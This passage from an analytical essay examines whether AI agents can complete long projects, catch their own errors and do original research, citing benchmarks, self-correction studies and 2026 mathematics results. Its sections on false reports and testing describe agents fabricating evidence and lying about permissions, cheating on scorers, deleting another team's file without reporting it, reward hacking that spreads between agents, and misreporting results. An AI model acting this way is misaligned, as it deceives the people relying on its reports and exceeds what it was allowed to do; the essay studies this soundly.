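The companies could get useful evidence most easily from their existing records. They could take a random sample of tasks delegated to agents, including those the agents failed, and time experienced staff who hadn't seen the tasks before as they attempt them. This would show how many of the tasks are impossible and how long the others take. The companies could also publish the 50% horizon next to the 80% one, since impossible tasks distort the 50% horizon much less.

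A good test of whether agents can carry long tasks through would use projects that take one experienced person about three months, or roughly 500 hours. An outside body would draw them at random from the plans of several companies, before anyone knew which projects suited an agent. Each agent would get the documents that a new employee gets and could ask staff questions, with every answer logged. Human teams would do a sample of the same projects, to show how often people fail at them. Specialists would decide whether to accept the work without knowing whether a person or an agent had done it.

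The number of projects needed depends on the success rate to be shown. Fourteen successes in a row, or 21 out of 22, would be good evidence of a success rate above 80%, because an agent at exactly 80% would do that well less than 5% of the time. Equally good evidence of a rate above 99% would take 299 successes in a row. Running that many three-month projects is far too expensive, so very high reliability will have to be shown on shorter tasks for some time.

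Results should include the cost per accepted project, which is the total spent on all attempts, plus the cost of people's help and checking, divided by the number of accepted projects. In a July note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) argues that money is a more natural basis than time for comparing what agents and people spend on a problem. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing on agents in a day. If each attempt costs $30,000 and 60% are accepted, each accepted project costs $50,000, excluding people's help and checking.

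If an agent had an 80% success rate, cost less than people and got no more help than a new employee gets, that would answer Naam's objection for work of that length. If it passed only on the projects with automatic tests, the benchmarks would have been measuring a much narrower ability than the length of their tasks suggests. If the human teams failed about as often as the agents, much of the gap would come from the tasks that companies assign.

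## Do agents find and fix their own mistakes?

An agent has hundreds of chances to make mistakes during a three-month project, so the result depends on how many it fixes as well as how many it makes. The agent that fixed the shop's tax calculation learned of its mistake from a failing test, whereas Sequoia's recruiting agent could only review its own work. Both count as self-correction, but they require different abilities. Coding agents constantly get outside feedback, but an automated researcher would often have to work without it, because misreading an experiment doesn't make a test fail.

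### What repair does to a long task

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent has an independent 2% chance of getting each step wrong, and any error left unrepaired ruins the result. Without repairs, the agent succeeds 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If it repairs 90% of its errors, the chance that a step stays wrong falls to 0.2%, and the agent succeeds 82% of the time.

But checking can also do damage. Suppose the agent doubts 1% of its correct steps as well, and spoils half of those by changing them. This adds 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.49%, to the share of wrong steps, and success falls to 50%. In general, the chance of success over *n* steps is

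(1 − *e*(1 − *dr*) − (1 − *e*)*fs*)^*n*

Here *e* is the share of steps that are wrong at first, *d* is the share of those errors that the agent detects, and *r* is the share of detected errors that it repairs. The false alarm rate *f* is the share of correct steps that the agent doubts, and *s* is the share of those doubted steps that it then makes wrong.

| Agent | Wrong steps left per 1,000 | Success over 100 steps |
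|---|---|---|
| 2% errors, no review | 20 | 13% |
| 2% errors, repairs 90% | 2 | 82% |
| 2% errors, repairs 90%, with false alarms | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.5% errors, no review | 5 | 61% |
| 0.5% errors, repairs 90%, with false alarms | 5.5 | 58% |

The last two rows show that a review that greatly helps a careless agent can slightly harm a careful one, because the careful agent has fewer errors to repair and more correct steps to spoil. A single figure for "self-correction" doesn't show this. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that detects half its errors and repairs all of those from one that detects every error but can repair only half. Without false alarms, both would succeed 37% of the time, but the first needs better checking and the second needs more skill.

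### Review without outside help

The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models answered questions, criticised their answers and answered again. GPT-4 got 95.5% of a sample of school maths problems right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to let it revise only wrong answers, it reached 97.5%. So GPT-4 could fix some errors, but it couldn't tell which answers needed fixing. Spoiling 5% of its correct answers would have lowered its score by 4.8 points, more than the 4.5 points it could have gained by fixing every wrong one.

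AI companies have since trained models to check their reasoning as they go. OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, had taught the models to try different strategies and "recognize their mistakes". *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without this training can recover when researchers plant errors in their reasoning. But a model may notice a planted error more easily than its own, because the misunderstanding that caused its own error may still be there when it checks.

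A similar experiment on five newer models, by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave much better results on some tasks. One was a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. These are hard to solve but easy to check, and unaided review removed about two-thirds of the errors. Another was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, in multiple-choice form. Their figures for how many answers changed give separate repair and spoiling rates:

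| Model | Puzzles: wrong answers repaired | Puzzles: correct answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers repaired | Exam: correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on the puzzles, 2.5 on the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

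All five exam scores still rose a little, though only two of the gains were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11% to 13.5% despite changing 77% of its correct answers to wrong ones, which was possible only because it had so few correct answers to begin with. That looks more like guessing again than finding errors. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would end up with far fewer correct steps if it spoiled them at anything close to that rate. But real agents can leave most of their steps alone, while this experiment prompted the models to revisit every answer. It also left out code and open-ended writing.

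Models seem to differ most in how well they detect their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%. The strongest model tested, from DeepSeek, corrected a smaller share of its errors than the weaker models did, perhaps because the errors a better model still makes are deeper. If the same is true of agents, they could fix a smaller share of their errors as they come to make fewer.

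*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested a method in which eight open models wrote out their reasoning one step at a time, picked the first faulty step and started again from the step before. When an answer key flagged the wrong answers, the method produced gains of 15–31%. Without the key, it did at least as well as methods that rewrite the whole answer. Passing a model's own criticism to its next attempt also helped, provided the model could judge its reasoning reliably. Unaided review therefore no longer fails as it did in 2023, at least where answers are easy to check. However, the exam results suggest that models still have trouble knowing when to leave an answer alone.

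### How well agents judge finished code

The most informative experiment on coding agents is in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Three models from late 2025 attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks usually require changing several files. Another copy of the same model then read each finished change and estimated the chance that it worked.

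All three were far too optimistic, but some correct code may have failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. To allow for this as generously as possible, the last column below counts 30 extra successes for each model.

| Model | Average predicted success | Measured success | Success with 30 more tasks counted |
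|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 57% |

Even then, every model overestimates its success, though Claude does so by only four points. The estimates also barely separated good code from bad, which lowering them all would not fix. Given one change that worked and one that failed, Claude's reviewer would rate the working one higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

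Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs instead of asking whether the code was correct. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that later failed an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the fix 25%. Across all the failed changes, the share that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. But the GPT reviewer's confidence fell by almost the same amount for working and failing code, so the instruction made it more doubtful without making it better at detecting failures. Claude's reviewer seemed to get better at telling working code from failing code, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

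Doubts during the work were hardly more useful. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success had dropped to 17%. It had dropped slightly more on tasks that later succeeded than on tasks that failed. An agent that abandoned work whenever its confidence fell would throw away a lot of good code.

These reviewers could read the code but not run it, so the experiment tests judgement without outside feedback. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found a similar optimism in eight models that acted in simulated environments. The models' assessments after a task were more accurate than their forecasts before it, but they still generally overestimated how much they had completed. Their progress reports also became more biased as the work went on, which is worrying for long projects. Early in a task an agent can safely report that nothing is finished, but later it has to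 check each new result and whether the old ones still hold.

### When an agent's report is false

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu recounts asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 2025 which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video made in the real test environment. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission and offered a video made another way. That video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he discovered that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

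An honest error leaves the evidence intact, so if Codex had only named the wrong change, anyone who ran the program before and after that change could have caught the mistake. The fake video would instead have made a reviewer who relied on it more confident in the wrong answer. Extra reviewers wouldn't help much. Two reviewers who each independently miss 10% of honest errors will both miss only 1%, but two who watch the same fake video will probably both believe it. This is true whether or not the agent had anything like an intention to deceive. More skilled agents should make fewer honest errors, but they could also fabricate more convincing evidence.

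How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 20 models and averages each model's share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8%, the highest, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

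Gray Swan's measure includes tampering with a scorer and crossing forbidden boundaries, so it isn't a rate of fabricated evidence. The scores are also quite uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could easily rank above or below models with similar scores. But the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too wide to be due to chance, which suggests that capable agents don't have to cheat often.

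Asking an agent whether it did something wrong is a weak safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five leading models in a set of cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts. When testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

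### What tests and other reviewers catch

Agents don't have to rely on introspection, and newer ones often create their own outside feedback. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote a script to compare its predictions with the game board. Cheating has also become rarer between some versions, with Claude Opus 5's rate of 14.1% more than three times that of Opus 5.5. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March. Fewer initial errors may account for some of that rise, but agents could hardly finish so much work of that length without fixing many of their own mistakes.

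Luu still found Codex useful. The next change it identified was the right one, and he reckons that it saved him a great deal of time. He recommends fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. People who tried a testing process like his immediately found bugs, including some that an agent misses when simply asked to audit the code. The chip company where Luu used to work had about 1,000 machines constantly running such tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and by default nobody reviewed code. Agents make this kind of testing affordable for ordinary software, but it needs a rule for recognising a wrong result, such as a crash, and there is no such rule for a research argument.

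Tests also miss mistakes in whatever they don't cover. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes systems that scored above 90 on examples they could see but averaged 9.9 on tests they couldn't. Some had failed to run, and others had fitted their solutions to the examples. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports a similar gap on SWE-CoWork, which simulates a software company with 26 colleagues. The two best agents passed about 63% of the tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Part of that gap arises because completing an assignment requires passing all its tests. An agent with an independent 63% chance of passing each of six tests would pass all six only about 6% of the time.

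A separate reviewer can catch one agent's cheating without deterring other agents from cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on teams of agents, with 20,111 agents in all. When the instructions promised that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat, 34% cheated if an AI reviewer had rejected it and 94% if it had been accepted.

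Human reviewers also miss mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used a coding agent were often highly confident in solutions with hidden defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. Logs can help catch problems that reviewers miss. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

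### Counting the errors that nobody catches

We don't know how often errors go undetected in long work that no program can grade. Epoch AI found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work on some judgement tasks, which is cause for concern. A trial could give agents several weeks' worth of research, such as analysing a messy dataset, along with their usual tools and AI reviewers. The agents would log each intermediate conclusion, revise it as they saw fit, and flag any they still doubted.

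Specialists would then audit a random sample, rerunning the work from the raw data so that fabricated evidence couldn't mislead them. Comparing the first and final versions would show how many errors the agents found and fixed, and how many correct conclusions they doubted or made wrong. The most important result would be the share of final conclusions that were wrong but nobody had marked as doubtful.

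Specialists will miss some errors too, but if two of them work separately, comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second specialist found half of the errors the first one found, so those 15 are probably about half of all errors, which puts the total near 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The true number will be higher if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

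To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without an undetected error, an agent can make no more than about one such error per 950 steps. Good evidence of that rate would require about 2,850 audited steps with no undetected errors. Human researchers also make mistakes they don't detect, so human teams should go through the same audit. An automated researcher might need a lower error rate than human teams, because thousands of copies could build on one wrong result before anyone noticed.

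## Can AI do original research?

An automated researcher would have to choose what to study as well as catch its own errors, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expected choosing to be harder to automate than coding. Suppose a researcher at an AI company notices that a model does badly in long conversations. She chooses to study this over a dozen other questions and forms an idea, perhaps that the training data had too few long conversations. She tests it by training two small models on different data. She checks whether the difference between them is real and decides whether it matters enough to change the data for the next large model. AI could be superb at some of these stages and poor at others. The most impressive results so far come from mathematics, where people chose nearly all the questions.

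### Solving problems that people have posed

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid of *n* points has slightly more than *n* such pairs, and Erdős thought no arrangement could have many more. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

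By July, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Under the conjecture, if a map is built from polynomials and the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is the same non-zero number everywhere, then polynomials can also undo the map. Anyone can check the counterexample by computing the determinant and seeing that two different points land in the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called it extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

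OpenAI then gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and on 6 October released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems posed. Almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the cost per result rises to between about $1,100 and $11,000, still far less than a mathematician's salary for the months such problems usually take.

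One of the October papers gave a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Their position governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models, which lowered the exponent to 1/2. For primes below 10²⁴, this reduces the possible error from around 10²¹ to around 10¹², ignoring smaller factors.

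djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. Since the unit distance and Jacobian results were both disproofs, one might suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. djbinder found no support for this. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release had almost the same share, 78 out of 372.

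So AI can solve many stated problems of the highest difficulty. But it takes a lot of human judgement to produce a list of famous open problems. Somebody had to notice each one, state it precisely and persuade others that it was worth years of work. As recently as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from questions posed by one man, Paul Erdős.

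### Whether the ideas are new

A solver must still find an idea that works, and mathematicians disagree about how original the AI's ideas are. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer said OpenAI's model had used a trick of his to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". Leech and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the October result on the zeta function. The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

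Both accounts fit an AI that knows an enormous number of techniques and is very good at seeing where they apply. But Sauer's point was that mathematicians also work from a small set of tricks, so combining known ideas hardly makes the AI unoriginal.

Outside mathematics, an idea that sounds good may fail when someone tries it. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two experiments with models from 2024 and 2025. Reviewers first judged a language model's research ideas more novel than researchers' ideas, though less feasible. When experts carried out both sets, the AI's advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the projects based on human ideas. Those models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with current ones. The results are still a good reason to distrust any measure of originality that assesses only proposals.

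### Carrying out the work and checking it

Agents carry out research best when a number measures success. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, which were then scored on hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 tasks.

Mathematics also has an unusually good way to check results. If someone translates a proof into a formal language such as Lean, a computer can verify every step. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. AI increasingly does the translating, a change that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered in November. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and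 colleagues consider this normal for frontier mathematics.

Experiments have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study of more than 25,000 agent runs, also with older models. About half of the reasoning records that researchers analysed contained untested claims, and agents rarely changed their beliefs when the evidence went against them.

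### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers use "taste" to mean skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the part of taste needed after the problem has been chosen. Its benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data and pretraining a small language model. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. Every model gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and the same coding agent, so better programming can't explain a better result.

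Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions and without AI advice. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. This is the best evidence yet that an AI can make some of the choices in AI research as well as people can. Many earlier tests of research judgement had models rank finished papers, but here the model had to commit to a choice before anyone knew how the experiment would turn out.

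The trend is harder to interpret. Compute multipliers have doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores relative to the expert's have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The difference could arise because progress on a research task usually slows down. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 10 hours and needs another 30 hours to reach 1.0. A model that scores 11% higher at every point reaches 1.0 after 10 hours. Its final score is 1.11 times the expert's, but its compute multiplier is 4.

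If both trends lasted another year, compute multipliers would grow sixteenfold and final scores by a factor of about 1.8. The compute multiplier is the relevant figure for forecasts that treat taste as a multiplier on computing. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model as an illustration, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that improvements in taste alone could sustain an accelerating loop rose from 51% to 88%. Both results assume that the benchmark reflects taste in frontier research and that the recent trend continues. The benchmark includes only tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, so it leaves out the conditions in which taste is probably hardest to acquire.

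### Choosing the question and judging what matters

There is less evidence on these stages, and it is much less favorable to AI. In METR's November update on the growing difficulty of measuring AI's research abilities, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and whether a high score would mean anything, without a program to check whether the choice was good.

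Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article quotes METR's labels, "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year ago and "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Opus 5.5. These statements can both be true if the bar is lower than usefulness to METR, for instance if a design can pass by being competent even when METR has no reason to run it. On that reading, models have improved a good deal in a year but still don't produce evaluations that an expert team would adopt. Reporting only that none were useful would be misleading because it would hide the improvement.

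In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had included a similar exercise, based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, in its September tests of Opus 5.5. Judging an argument resembles judging a research plan, since both depend on spotting the weak step. But such a test compares models' scores with human ratings, so a model would lose marks for finding a flaw that the raters had missed.

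Attempts to have agents do a whole project have had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the study behind Kirgis and colleagues' report, researchers who had written papers on the same two questions reviewed the agents' papers and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. The other, David Africa, thought the experiments looked as if they had been chosen after the fact. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers had a stake in the questions, but both reviewers complained of poor motivation, a lack of novelty and unreadable prose.

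*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) went further by leaving the question to the agent, which produced five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers considered the papers suitable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. People still did some of the choosing, because the one or two sentences they wrote to set the research area strongly affected the research the agent produced. METR (2026) had noticed a related weakness in June, when Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task and prioritized the wrong information.

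Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted on 11 September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI can now solve major problems. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because people generally had to develop new theory to do it, and others could then use that theory. If nobody has digested the proof, a solution is no longer a good sign that understanding has advanced.

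The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more enthusiastic about the October results, but he also wants human understanding to remain central. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He adds that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

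That alternative is the one that matters for superintelligence, which doesn't require people to understand anything. The October release already shows signs of it. One paper settles whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if the equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results in the release, and four further papers cite the result on the zeta function. So AI can build on its own theorems when somebody poses the next problem. Whether it would have known which theorems were worth building on is a separate question, and part of the medallists' complaint is that a count of solved problems doesn't measure this.

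### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Graders scored the work against a list of requirements based on the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

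*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which covered six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Capabilities Index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The models failed mostly through poor judgement. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. In October, models had suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low for them to finish their work, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about what the models could do. A human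 researcher might also set the limit too low, but a good one would investigate the missing answers.

Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier ones. The headline result that no model passed any task is also weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, only tasks that models fail will remain. The models' specific errors are more informative than the number of passes, and they match what METR and the paper reviewers saw.

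### From mathematics to AI research

Proponents of the short route hope that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis will soon find better ways to train AI. This hope has some basis, because a long proof requires many decisions about which approach to pursue and when to give up, and making them takes a kind of taste. But the mathematical results came from a setting that differs from most AI research in several ways.

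| | Mathematics in the October release | TasteVal | Research on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | People | People | The researcher has to |
| One attempt | About 3 hours of one agent's computing | Up to 40 hours on one chip | Anything up to a large training run |
| How a success shows itself | A proof that a reader or computer can check | A score on hidden data | Often only when someone tries it at full scale |

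OpenAI's model failed on about nine problems in ten. That success rate is fine when each attempt takes little computing power, as in small AI experiments. At 40 chip-hours each, 4,000 attempts would take 160,000 chip-hours, which a company with 100,000 chips could supply in under two hours. But if testing an idea properly takes 10,000 chips for a week, the same company could test only about 520 such ideas a year, even if it did nothing else, so it would have to choose them well.

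The pace of research also depends on how long experiments take. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a larger cluster allows more experiments per round, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results. If each result takes a month, there are only 12 rounds in a year, however many agents are available.

Noise is the other difference, because two training runs with the same recipe don't give exactly the same result. Suppose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, and a new recipe is truly one point better. With one run of each recipe, the new one scores higher only 76% of the time. Raising that to 98% takes eight runs of each. Trying many ideas makes the problem worse. If agents test 100 useless ideas once each against a well-measured baseline, the luckiest will appear to gain about 2.5 points. A false proof can also look convincing, but more careful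 reading exposes it without any more training runs.

Scores on existing benchmarks give only weak evidence about whether skill carries over. Lee broke Epoch's index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The ranking changes between two fields where work can be checked, though the three-point gap in software engineering is about the size of the uncertainty Epoch gives for a model's overall score.

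TasteVal is much better evidence of a link, because its models had to learn from real training runs and the best one did so more efficiently than the experts. This makes the critics' strongest claim, that agents have no research judgement, hard to maintain. It is still unclear whether that judgement holds up when feedback takes months and agents must come up with the question themselves. In the few tests of this so far, agents have done badly.

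### A blind test of research choices

A decisive test would have AI choose whole research programmes, which teams would carry out to see what they produced. An outside body would pick 30 areas of AI research and set a budget of computing and staff for each. In every area, an AI and an experienced researcher would each propose a programme, using only what was public on a given date. An editor would rewrite both proposals in the same style, and teams of equal skill would carry them out without knowing who had proposed them. Programmes change as results come in, so the AI and the researcher would each receive their own results through a go-between and decide the next step, much as in TasteVal.

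A third programme in each area should be a random pick from the AI's own list of ideas. If the programmes the AI chose do no better than the random ones, it can generate ideas but can't rank them, and a company would still need people to choose among them.

Judges would compare the results after 18 months. The organisers should set the main measures in advance, such as how much computing a new method saves at ten times the scale of the original experiments, whether outsiders can reproduce the result, and how many other teams have adopted it. Asking reviewers at the start which proposal looks better would be quicker, but in one earlier case the results of the finished work contradicted such opinions.

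If the AI's programme beat the researcher's in at least 20 of the 30 areas, that would be good evidence that the AI chooses better, because equally good choosers would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Fifteen wins would not show that the two are equally good, since the AI's true win rate could then be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Counting wins also ignores the size of each discovery, and a few discoveries can be worth more than all the rest. If one programme in 20 leads to a major advance, a chooser with 30 programmes still has a 21% chance of getting none. The organisers would need to repeat the test with new areas before they could say much about these rare successes, which may be an automated researcher's most important contribution.

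## Can agents learn what they were not trained to do?

An AI that chose better research programmes than people in all 30 areas would be an excellent AI researcher, but it might still run a hospital badly. Superintelligence covers practically every field, while companies have trained coding agents largely on tasks whose results a program can mark right or wrong. The skills agents gain from those tasks must therefore carry over to other fields, or agents must have another way to learn those fields.

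### How training on checkable tasks works

A common version of reinforcement learning scores each attempt at a programming problem 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, then subtracts the average score for that problem. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successes more likely and the steps in the failures slightly less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Companies therefore need huge numbers of problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

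The ARC Prize Foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that today's reasoning models can automate any field they already know well from their initial training, provided they get exact feedback on their answers.

Sequoia's recruiting job fails the second condition. A founder can't hire eight people for the same post to compare them, and the result of the one hire takes time to emerge and depends on the pay, the boss and luck as well as on the agent's choice. Another model could instead grade the agent's shortlists immediately. Random grading mistakes would mostly cancel out over thousands of attempts, but consistent ones would not. For example, if the grader gives higher scores to confident summaries, the agent will learn to write them.

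Something like this may have happened to GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the model solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted, and that it seemed very good at pleasing an AI grader. This is one reviewer's impression, though he reports that most users' feedback was also negative.

### Reed's argument

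Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that companies could fully automate AI research and still not get superintelligence soon afterwards. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Automated researchers confined to a data centre would keep improving whatever they could score. Their models would seem to be approaching superintelligence, but the improvement wouldn't carry over to work outside the data centre.

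Reed assumes that AI gets good at what it gets to practise. He points out that models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are not close to being able to practise law. He expects this unevenness to last because it reflects the training data. Training exercises are also slow to build. Mechanize, a company that makes them for AI developers, describes an engineer spending a week on each exercise to fix a single failure seen in a leading model.

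For most work, the data an AI would need for practice doesn't exist. Programmers have left a huge public record of their actual work, which is code. In other fields the internet mostly holds descriptions of the work and advice about it, and Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, meaning that no public archive records how founders negotiate a round of investment. Much more efficient learning wouldn't solve this, because an AI would still need some examples to learn from.

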